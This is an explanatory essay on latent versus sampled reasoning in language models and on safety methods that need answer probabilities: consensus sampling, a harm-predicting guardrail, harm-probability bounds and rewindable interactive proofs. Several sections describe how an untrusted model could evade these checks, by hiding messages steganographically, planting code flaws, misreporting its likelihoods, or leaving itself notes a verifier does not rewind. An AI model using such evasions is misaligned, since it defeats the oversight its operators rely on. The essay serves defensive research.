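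The theorem concerns speed. A looped model can also reproduce any written reasoning that involves no random choices, provided it runs as many loops as there are written steps. So for problems with one right answer, the theory gives no reason to expect exact likelihoods to reduce accuracy.

### Counting solutions and sampling them evenly

Random choices matter when a model must produce many different valid answers with the right frequencies. Xu and Sato connect this to approximate counting.

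Take the formula "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)". It is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning that it is true whenever at least one of its clauses is true, and a clause is true when all its conditions hold. Of the eight ways to set the three variables, three make the formula true: 110, 111 and 011. Nobody knows an efficient way to count the solutions exactly for large DNF formulas, but a randomized method by Karp and Luby gives a good estimate:

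1. Count the solutions of each clause separately. Each clause here has two, for a total of four, which counts 111 twice.
2. Pick a clause at random, in proportion to its count, and then pick one of its solutions at random.
3. Record a hit if no earlier clause is also true for that solution.
4. Multiply the hit rate by the total from step 1.

In the example, the true hit rate is 3/4, and $4 \times 3/4 = 3$. With $m$ clauses, the hit rate is at least $1/m$, so the method never has to estimate the probability of an extremely rare event.

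This is a *fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme*, or FPRAS, which estimates a count to within any chosen relative error $\varepsilon$, with failure probability at most $\delta$, in time polynomial in the input size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. An FPTAS guarantees the same accuracy without randomness. Xu and Sato note that DNF counting has an FPRAS but no known FPTAS. Their theorem assumes that some problems have an FPRAS but no FPTAS. It also requires the problem to be *self-reducible*, which means that fixing the first part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

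Now suppose a model should output each solution with equal probability, one token at a time. If $N(w)$ is the number of solutions that begin with the string $w$, the correct probability for the next token is

$$p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{N(y_1 \dots y_i)}{N(y_1 \dots y_{i-1})}.$$

In the example, the first bit should be 1 with probability 2/3, since two of the three solutions begin with 1. If the first bit is 1, the second should be 1 with probability 1, and the third should be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The solution 111 therefore gets a probability of $2/3 \times 1 \times 1/2 = 1/3$.

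A model with sampled reasoning can approximate these probabilities. Its random tokens serve as coin flips, so it can run any efficient randomized algorithm in its trace, including one that estimates the counts.

The proof that deterministic latent reasoning can't do the same works by contradiction. Suppose a deterministic model computes each token's probability to within a small relative error. Then anyone can count the solutions as follows:

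1. Run the model and always choose the most likely token, which leads to one valid solution $y$.
2. Multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get $p(y \mid x)$.
3. Since every solution has a probability of $1/N$, where $N$ is the total number of solutions, calculate $N \approx 1/p(y \mid x)$.

An error of at most 0.05% per token keeps the count for a 100-token solution within about 5% of the true value. Every step is efficient and deterministic, so the result is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), which the assumption rules out for some of these problems.

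### Why the limit comes with exact likelihoods

The proof assumes only that an efficient deterministic procedure computes the token probabilities, not that the reasoning is hidden. The same limit therefore applies to an ordinary model that answers directly, and to one that writes a greedy trace and then samples its answer, even though that trace is readable. The proof doesn't cover latent models with random noise, but their answer likelihoods are averages over the noise.

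Suppose a model with sampled traces outputs every solution to $x$ with equal probability. An efficient deterministic method for summing over its traces would give $p(y \mid x)$ for any solution $y$, and $1/p(y \mid x)$ is the number of solutions. Computing this sum is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions.

Sampling can be easier than calculating probabilities because a sampler doesn't need to compute the probability of its output. One example is sampling graph colourings in which no two neighbouring vertices share a colour. The sampler starts from any valid colouring and repeatedly tries to change a random vertex to a random colour, keeping the change if the colouring remains valid. With enough colours, this soon produces nearly uniform samples. The sampler never computes the number of valid colourings, whereas a model with exact likelihoods has to compute probabilities that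 reveal this number.

### What the experiments test

Xu and Sato tested both problems and found that written reasoning did better on each. For DNF counting, they trained one model to write out single trials of Karp and Luby's method, then averaged the results of many. They trained a looped model on 100,000 formulas to give the count directly, with up to 1,000 loops. For graph colouring, one model wrote out the sequence of random changes, while the looped model learned only from the final colourings.

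These results are weak evidence for the theorem. Only the written-reasoning models learned the steps of a good algorithm, so the training data could explain much of the difference. The colouring problems were also tiny. A graph with three vertices and five colours has at most $5^3 = 125$ colourings, so a deterministic program could list them all and compute every probability exactly. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows for large problems, so any failure of the looped model on this task must come from its design or training.

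A fairer test would be to train the looped model on the correct next-token probabilities. The earlier N-Queens results suggest that determinism is only a small disadvantage at moderate board sizes. On 10×10 boards, an ordinary model with exact answer likelihoods found about as many different solutions as GRAM did with its learned noise.

### The conjecture that randomness is unnecessary

The theorem's assumption conflicts with P = BPP, which many complexity theorists expect to be true. P is the class of yes/no questions that efficient deterministic algorithms can answer, and BPP is the class that efficient randomized algorithms can answer with a small chance of error. If the two classes are equal, any yes/no question that an efficient randomized algorithm can answer in this way can also be answered by an efficient deterministic one.

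One can turn approximate counting into yes/no questions by asking whether the count is above some threshold, then narrowing down the threshold. If deterministic algorithms could answer these questions, every FPRAS would give an FPTAS, and the assumption behind the theorem would be false. (Strictly, this needs a slightly stronger conjecture, because the randomized answer is unreliable when the count is very close to the threshold. The main evidence for P = BPP supports the stronger version too.)

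That evidence comes from pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short seed into a long string that looks random to a given class of algorithms. Such generators exist if certain problems are hard enough for circuits. A deterministic algorithm could then try every seed and combine the results. With 20-bit seeds, that would take about a million runs, so removing the randomness could be efficient in theory and still require a great deal of computation.

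The question was still open in autumn 2026. Aaronson (2026) says in *Podcast about the Topic* that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October included a proof that L = BPL, which removes randomness from algorithms that use very little memory, but no proof that P = BPP. In June, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) had described even simulating BPP deterministically in subexponential time as out of reach.

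Expert opinion isn't reliable here. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) describes how AI systems refuted several trusted hardness assumptions in a single month, including the exponential time hypothesis. The algorithm that refuted it can also count a formula's solutions exactly, but not in polynomial time, so it doesn't settle the assumption that Xu and Sato need. Belief in P = BPP also rests on unproved hardness assumptions.

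The permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones counts the ways to pair up two groups of equal size when only certain pairs are allowed. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a paper by an internal Claude model with a proof, formalized in the proof-checking language Lean, that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. This result is about exact counting, so it doesn't rule out efficient approximation, which would be enough for a model that samples almost evenly.

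A further objection is that a model could store one random string in its weights and use it in place of fresh random numbers. The objection is based on a theorem that Adleman proved in 1978. Suppose a randomized algorithm fails with probability at most $2^{-2n}$ on each input of $n$ bits. There are $2^n$ such inputs, so a random string causes a failure on at least one of them with probability at most $2^n \times 2^{-2n} = 2^{-n}$. Almost any string therefore works for every input of that size.

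Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input size in their results on parallel problems, but their counting results require one model for all sizes. If the counting results also allowed a different model for each size, the separation would disappear, because a deterministic latent model could have a suitable string built in for each size. The parallel advantage doesn't depend on this choice in the same way, since related work they cite finds it for looped models even when one model must handle all sizes.

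A deployed model's context window limits the size of its inputs, so a developer could in principle pick one long random string and publish it with the weights. The difficulty would be computation, because to make failures rare enough for all inputs of 1,000 bits, the model would have to repeat the basic estimate thousands of times in its latent reasoning for every prompt.

A cryptographic version of the limit avoids both objections. Suppose a fast generator turns 100 random bits into a 200-bit string. A model with sampled reasoning could write the 100 bits in its trace and output the resulting string. At most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings can appear, so a typical output has a probability of around $2^{-100}$. A model that approximated this distribution and had exact likelihoods would have to give nearly all other strings far lower probabilities. Anyone could then use its likelihoods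 to tell the generator's outputs from truly random strings, which a secure generator is supposed to prevent.

This argument assumes that secure generators exist, which is also unproved, but it is compatible with P = BPP. It also covers models that change with the input size, if the generator is secure against attackers that can also change with the input size. Sampled reasoning can therefore probably produce some distributions that no model with efficient exact likelihoods can represent. But strings built to look random are an extreme case, and nobody has shown that ordinary questions require such distributions.

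### Exact probabilities can still be misleading

An exact answer likelihood is the probability that the model will output an answer, not the probability that the answer is true. In a *calibrated* model, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are correct. Computing these probabilities exactly doesn't make a model calibrated.

Coconut's results on GSM8K are an extreme example of high likelihood with low accuracy. Hao and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model's chosen answer had a likelihood of exactly 1 on every problem, yet only 34.1% of its answers were right. Correct answers can also have low likelihoods when a question has many of them. If a model samples evenly from 1,000 valid solutions, each has a likelihood of 0.001.

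## Safety methods that need answer probabilities

Some proposed safeguards compare how likely several models are to produce the same output, so they need access to those likelihoods. The main example is *consensus sampling*, from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). It combines several models, some of which may be unsafe, and favours outputs that enough of them could plausibly have produced. If it finds none, it abstains and returns nothing.

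The method targets harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image (steganography) or plant a security flaw in a long program. Cryptographers have proved that some of these tricks are undetectable from the output alone. But an output with a hidden message is usually far more likely under the model that hid it than under other models.

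### The algorithm

The operator picks $k$ models, a number $s$ of them to treat as safe (without knowing which), and a maximum number of rounds $R$. Below, $p_i(y)$ is short for model $i$'s answer likelihood $p_i(y \mid x)$. For each prompt, the algorithm works like this:

1. Choose one of the $k$ models at random and sample an output $y$ from it.
2. Compute $p_i(y)$ for all $k$ models.
3. Divide the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities by the average of all $k$, and return $y$ with that probability.
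4. If $y$ was rejected, start a new round. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and $s = 2$. If the models assign probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 to an output, the two smallest average 0.09 and all three average 0.10, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability $0.09/0.10 = 0.9$. If an unsafe model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a flawed program and the other two each assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts the program with probability of about 0.000006.

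Only step 2 needs likelihood access. Kalai and colleagues assume that language models provide it, because multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of an answer. This works for models that answer directly, but for a model that samples a trace first, each $p_i(y)$ is a sum over all possible traces. No step requires reading the model's reasoning, so the method would work just as well with reasoning in latent states.

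### Why the risk stays low

Let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs. A model's risk is the probability that its output is in $U$. Kalai and colleagues prove that the algorithm's risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The bound holds for every $U$, so nobody has to specify which outputs are unsafe.

The proof is short. Let $f(y)$ be the average of all $k$ probabilities and $g(y)$ the average of the $s$ smallest. A round proposes $y$ with probability $f(y)$ and accepts it with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, so it returns $y$ with probability $g(y)$. If $S$ is the set of the $s$ safest models, then

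$$g(y) \le \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(y),$$

because no group of $s$ models can have a lower average than the $s$ smallest values. Adding this up over all $y$ in $U$ shows that a single round returns an unsafe output with a probability no higher than the average risk of the models in $S$. With at most $R$ rounds, the total is at most $R$ times that.

Each round returns an output with probability $Z = \sum_y g(y)$, so the algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$ over $R$ rounds. More rounds reduce abstention but weaken the bound, although the multiplier never exceeds $1/Z$. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

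$Z$ depends on the *overlap* of the safe models, which is the probability mass they place on the same outputs:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_y \min_{i \in S} p_i(y).$$

If more than half of the models are safe, $Z$ is at least $\Delta(S)/s$, whatever the unsafe models do. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability that the algorithm abstains is at most $0.9^R$ after $R$ rounds. This bound is 35% after ten rounds and falls below 1% after 44. Without a safe majority, the risk bound still holds, but unsafe models may be able to force the algorithm to abstain.

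The bound also limits how much of a hidden message a response can leak. Unsafe models can influence the result only by affecting which of $R$ safe samples the algorithm returns, or whether it abstains. That is a choice among $R+1$ options, so a response can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or about 2.3 bits for $R = 4$. But leaks can add up over many prompts, and 29 such responses could carry a 67-bit secret.

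Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular prompt triggers, and to defeat the method an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than $k - s$ models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and some work on many models.

### The image test

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. They used 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and three sources of images. Two sampled normally from Janus. The third used a published steganography scheme to hide a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image. The third source's 150 images looked ordinary, but the matching decoder recovered the full number from all of them.

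| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the three sources | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 1$ | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 2$ | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 3$ | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 4$ | 0% | 0% |

These results are close to what the theory predicts. For a given prompt and key, the steganographic source always produces the same image, so it gives that image a probability of 1 and every other image 0. An ordinary image has the same small probability $p$ under the other two sources, so the algorithm accepts it with probability $(p/2)/(2p/3) = 3/4$. Two thirds of the candidates are ordinary, so each round should succeed half the time. The expected abstention rates are therefore 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the measured rates differ from them by much less than the uncertainty of a test with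 30 prompts.

The test was very favourable to the method because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the attacker did not try to imitate them. Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. In a second, synthetic test, the outputs were 64-bit strings and the safe sources differed slightly. The algorithm suppressed longer hidden messages more strongly, because safe sources are less likely to produce them by chance.

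### Applying it to models that reason first

Neither experiment used a model that reasons before it answers. For such a model, the operator could carry out step 2 in at least four ways.

With deterministic latent reasoning, each model computes its latent states once per prompt and then scores each candidate in one pass. The bound and the abstention rate apply exactly as above. With three models and four rounds, this takes three chains of latent states and at most 12 scoring passes.

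The operator can also treat the trace as part of the output. The probability of a trace and an answer together is a simple product, so models that write out their reasoning can score each other's traces. The bound then covers the trace too, including any message hidden in it. But two models now overlap only if they are likely to write the same trace. Suppose a trace has 1,000 points with two possible wordings, and one model picks the first wording with probability 0.6 while the other picks it with probability 0.4. If the choices are independent, the overlap is at most

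$$\left(2\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^{1000} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-9},$$

even if both models always reach the same answer. Real differences may add up more slowly, since a model that reads half a trace in one style will often continue in that style, as Kalai and colleagues point out for long outputs.

A third option is to estimate each $p_i(y)$ by averaging over sampled traces. If every estimate is within a relative error $\eta$ of the true value, the risk multiplier grows from $R$ to at most $R(1+\eta)/(1-\eta)$, which is $1.22R$ for errors of 10%. But estimating a rare answer's probability this accurately takes far too many traces, and the bound matters most for outputs that are very rare under the safe models.

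With fewer traces, an unsafe model can break the bound. Suppose the safe model gives a harmful program a probability of one in a million after every trace. The unsafe model does the same after 99% of its traces but always writes the program after the other 1%. The operator uses these two models with $s = 1$, samples a candidate, and estimates both likelihoods from 100 new traces per model.

The harmful program comes up in about 0.5% of rounds. There is a 37% chance that none of the unsafe model's 100 new traces is one of the bad 1%. When that happens, the two models appear to agree perfectly and the algorithm accepts the program. A round therefore returns the harmful program about 0.18% of the time, roughly 1,800 times as often as the bound allows.

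### Scoring answers against a fresh trace

The fourth option avoids this problem by using the same traces to propose and score answers. In each round, every model $i$ draws a fresh trace $z_i$. The operator picks a model, samples an answer from it given its trace, and scores that answer under each model given that model's own trace. If a model's randomness lies in its initial latent state, the operator draws a fresh state instead.

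Once the traces are drawn, this is an ordinary round of consensus sampling in which model $i$ has the distribution $p_i(y \mid z_i)$. The round returns $y$ with probability

$$g_z(y) \le \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(y \mid z_i).$$

Averaging each $p_i(y \mid z_i)$ over traces gives the answer likelihood $p_i(y)$. The original bound therefore holds on average over the traces, without anyone having to compute an answer likelihood. The risk in a particular round can be higher, for example if a normally safe model draws a bad trace.

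The cost is more frequent abstention. The sum of the $s$ smallest of $k$ numbers is the minimum, over all groups of $s$, of the group's sum. Each group's sum is a linear function of the numbers, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

$$\bar{Z} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_y g_z(y)\Big] \le \sum_y g(y) = Z.$$

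Each round draws new traces, so the algorithm abstains with probability $(1-\bar{Z})^R$, which is at least $(1-Z)^R$.

Suppose two models each give answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and $s = 1$. With exact likelihoods, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so $Z = 1$ and the first round always succeeds. If each trace instead determines the answer, a round succeeds only when both traces lead to the same answer, which has probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. The returned answers also shift towards A, the more common answer, which makes up $0.36/0.52 = 69\%$ of them instead of 60%.

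The loss is much larger when there are many possible answers. If both models choose evenly among 1,000 answers and each trace determines its model's answer, a round succeeds one time in 1,000, while with exact likelihoods it would still succeed every time.

The operator can recover some of the lost overlap by drawing $N$ traces per model in each round and averaging the conditional probabilities. The bound still holds if the candidate comes from one of these same traces, because the averages are then the distributions that the round samples from. For the two-answer example, the chance of success per round rises slowly:

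| Traces per model in each round | Chance that the round returns an answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| Exact likelihoods | 1.00 |

Reasoning models can therefore use consensus sampling without exact likelihoods. Exact likelihoods add overlap, so the algorithm abstains less often for the same number of rounds.

| Method | What the models score | Risk bound | Chance that a round returns an answer |
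|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic latent reasoning | The answer | Holds | $Z$ |
| Trace as part of the output | The trace and the answer together | Holds, and covers the trace | At most $Z$, and near zero if the traces differ |
| Estimates from separate traces | The answer, averaged over other traces | Can fail badly | Near $Z$ with enough traces |
| Fresh trace per model and round | The answer, given each model's trace | Holds on average over traces | At most $Z$, and lower the more the trace affects the answer |

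Scoring against fresh traces isn't always worse than counting the trace as output. If the two models in the example were identical copies, they would agree on the probability of each trace, so every round would succeed when the trace is counted.

Making the reasoning deterministic doesn't always increase overlap either. If the operator gave each model in the example a fixed seed for its trace, the likelihoods would be exact, but each model would give only one answer to a given prompt. For 48% of pairs of seeds, the two answers would differ, and more rounds wouldn't help.

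Latent reasoning has the same problem if its fixed computation commits to one answer. To provide the full overlap, a single run must spread probability over the answers as widely as an average over many traces would, for example 0.6 on one answer and 0.4 on another. This may be possible, since Gozeten and colleagues proved that one deterministic run can equal an average over paths, but their proof holds only under certain conditions.

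### Low overlap and attempts to increase it

Exact likelihoods show how much models overlap on their answers, but they don't increase that overlap. Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation. They cite Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), whose experiments showed little overlap in long outputs even between models trained the same way.

Short and tightly specified answers are more promising. For a yes-or-no question, two models overlap to the extent that their answer probabilities agree. Kalai and colleagues also suggest chemical formulas and factual identifications. Latent reasoning could help most with these tasks, because the model might reason in latent states and then give a short answer with an exact likelihood. A strict answer format would also help, since each wording counts as a separate output.

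For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards a common distribution. For example, a small model that is unlikely to hide anything could write the output, while larger models supply short hints or check the result. A large model's long reasoning would then affect the output only through the hint or the check.

A simpler change is to multiply every acceptance probability by $2^L$, capping the result at 1. This reduces abstention but raises the risk multiplier to $2^L R$ and allows $L$ more bits to leak. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this change may be acceptable if the attacker knows little about the safe models and so can't easily imitate them.

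*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling that never abstains. It stores rejected candidates as it runs. If all $R$ rounds fail, it keeps up to $s$ candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one whose $n-s$ largest model probabilities have the highest sum, where $n$ is the number of models. The paper reports that the variant is safer and more useful than the original method and runs at a similar speed.

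The new risk bound is $R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R \rho(U)$, where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the probability that the fallback returns something unsafe. The last term, which the paper treats as negligible, is negligible only if $R$ is large compared with $1/Z$. If $Z$ is one in a billion and $R$ is 10, the fallback produces nearly every output.

This can go wrong in the image test's set-up, where all four rounds should fail about 6% of the time with $R = 4$. The fallback then keeps two candidates. In 59% of these cases, at least one has the hidden number, and the variant returns that candidate because its own source gives it a probability of 1. The variant would therefore return a hidden number for about 3.7% of prompts, while the original algorithm would almost never return one.

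### Who computes an untrusted model's probabilities

The bound holds whatever distribution an unsafe model has, but only if the probabilities used in step 2 are the ones the model samples from. Suppose an unsafe model always outputs the same flawed program, but its provider reports the program's probability as one in a billion, which is also the probability the safe model assigns it. With two models and $s = 1$, the reported probabilities agree perfectly, so the algorithm accepts the program whenever it picks the unsafe model, which is half the time.

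The operator therefore needs to run the models on its own hardware and compute the probabilities itself. Otherwise, it would have to trust an outside company to supply the samples and scores, and OpenAI's current models don't return token probabilities when they reason.

Having the weights isn't quite enough for looped models, because scoring also has to match generation. An attacker who supplies the weights could perhaps exploit any mismatch by training the model to behave badly only when it generates text.

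### Copyright protection by agreement

Consensus sampling builds on a copyright method by Vyas, Kakade and Barak. As Kalai and colleagues describe it, the method trains separate models on non-overlapping parts of the data and samples only outputs that the models agree on. If a protected text appears in only one part, the models trained on the others should be very unlikely to reproduce it. One version of the method is similar to consensus sampling with $s = 1$.

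This method also needs the likelihood of a complete output under each model, so sampled reasoning causes the same difficulty. Latent reasoning would make the likelihoods exact, but copyright disputes often concern long passages, where overlap is lowest. Deterministic reasoning may also be less useful here, because repeating a memorized passage probably takes little reasoning. A model that answers without reasoning first already has exact likelihoods.

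### A predictor that estimates harm

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates a different kind of probability, which is how likely a statement is to be true given the system's training data. One use is as a guardrail that predicts the harm an action or an answer would cause.

The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system gives its answer with the log-odds if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. If the probability of harm is 0.02 with the answer and 0.01 without it, the difference is

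$$\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.70.$$

A threshold of 0.5 would block this answer.

The predictor outputs the probability as a number, so the guardrail doesn't need the likelihood of any output string. The exact likelihood that an ordinary model answers "yes" when asked whether an action is harmful wouldn't be a substitute, because the chance that the model says "yes" isn't the chance that the action is harmful. Bengio and colleagues would label most of the predictor's training text as claims that someone made, so that it learns about facts instead of imitating what people say. The predictor would then have to estimate separately whether each claim is true.

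The predictor can answer in one pass, or it can reason through intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. Exact reasoning would also require an intractable sum here, over the truth values of enormously many statements. Bengio and colleagues therefore train a second component, the Explainer, to propose a few relevant statements, and the predictor averages over several such sets. This average has sampling error, which matters most when the estimated harm is close to the threshold.

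Deterministic latent reasoning could remove the sampling error by doing the extra computation in a single pass, but the result could still be wrong, and the statements would disappear. Bengio and colleagues rely on these statements to make the reasoning auditable, and the predictor checks each one by assigning it a probability. They acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words. More hidden computation would probably worsen this problem, so their proposal depends on readability in a way that consensus sampling doesn't.

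Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem doesn't depend on answer likelihoods either. It shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. The second is how much training can increase that share. They argue that both should be small if training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They haven't measured either factor, and they describe requirements for the system more than a finished design.

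### Bounds on the probability of harmful output

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is harmful, which is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful responses. They treat the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and a separate classifier decides whether the text so far is harmful. Once a text is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful too.

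Listing the whole tree of possible responses is impossible, but the total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. This bound holds even if the search uses unproven shortcuts. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to find a harmful direction, then prioritize likely branches whose activations point in that direction.

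They tested the method with a budget of 1,000 tokens and counted a response as harmful if it contained any term from a short list. On one prompt for the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 at temperature 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful response, while the search proved a lower bound of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ on the probability of one. At temperature 0.2, the bound was about $4 \times 10^{-19}$. On a prompt for Microsoft's Phi-4 at temperature 1, it was about $2 \times 10^{-14}$.

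The upper bounds are much weaker because they come from ordinary sampling and hold only with 95% confidence. For the Llama prompt at temperature 1, the upper bound was 0.052, about 100,000 times the lower bound. Proving an upper bound of one in a million at this confidence level takes about 3.7 million samples, even if none of them is harmful.

For a model with a written trace, each branch of the tree has to include a whole trace, so its probability is tiny, though the lower bound is still valid. The search also can't stop when something dangerous appears in the trace, because the model may go on to refuse. With deterministic latent reasoning, the tree starts after the latent states and contains only answer tokens, so a search of the same size can cover far more of the probability.

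For short answers, this would also give a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of harm. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so if the search finds complete harmless answers with a total probability of 0.9999, the probability of harm is at most 0.0001. The same calculation works for an ordinary model that answers directly. Latent reasoning could extend it to harder questions, if the model can solve them without writing out its reasoning. Nazeri and colleagues tested only ordinary Llama and Phi models.

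### Proofs that rewind the model

Some checks need control over a model's state rather than access to its probabilities. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) introduces rewindable interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the result of a computation by a powerful but untrusted model, the prover. The verifier can save the prover's state, ask it a question, and then restore the saved state before asking another, so the prover can't use earlier questions to shape its later answers.

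Suppose a model has used thousands of human judgments to reach a conclusion. Checking it takes four steps:

1. The prover computes a long encoded record of its work, including every judgment it claims to have used.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state and asks for a few randomly chosen parts of the record, restoring the state before each question.
3. The verifier checks that these parts fit together as a valid computation would.
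4. It obtains a few of the judgments itself and compares them with the record.

The method works for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments change. If the result is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments in the record must be false, so checking about $1/\varepsilon$ judgments is likely to expose a false one.

Guan and colleagues tested this on majority votes by an image classifier that sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit at a time. The largest votes combined about 67 million ($2^{26}$) classifier outputs. The verifier checked about 80 of them and took an eighth of the time needed to recompute the vote, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct computation. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could have estimated a simple majority without any proof by sampling about 80 outputs.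 The method would be more useful for computations that process the judgments further or use earlier judgments to choose later ones.

The verifier needs neither answer likelihoods nor readable reasoning. The prover can be random, as long as the saved state includes the source of its random numbers. For a model that writes out its reasoning, that state is essentially the text so far and the state of the random number generator. For a latent model, it also includes the latent vectors. Both kinds of state are easy to save, although Guan and colleagues' efficiency figures don't count the copying. If the prover were a neural network, small rounding differences after restoring a saved state might make an honest prover contradict itself.

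The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write files or send messages could leave itself notes about earlier questions, so the verifier would have to cut off this access or rewind the whole environment.

Rewindable proofs and consensus sampling also address different dangers. A rewindable proof can show that a result is correct, but hiding a credit card number in an image doesn't make the image incorrect. Detecting that kind of harm requires comparing the image's probability under several models, and rewinding doesn't provide those probabilities.
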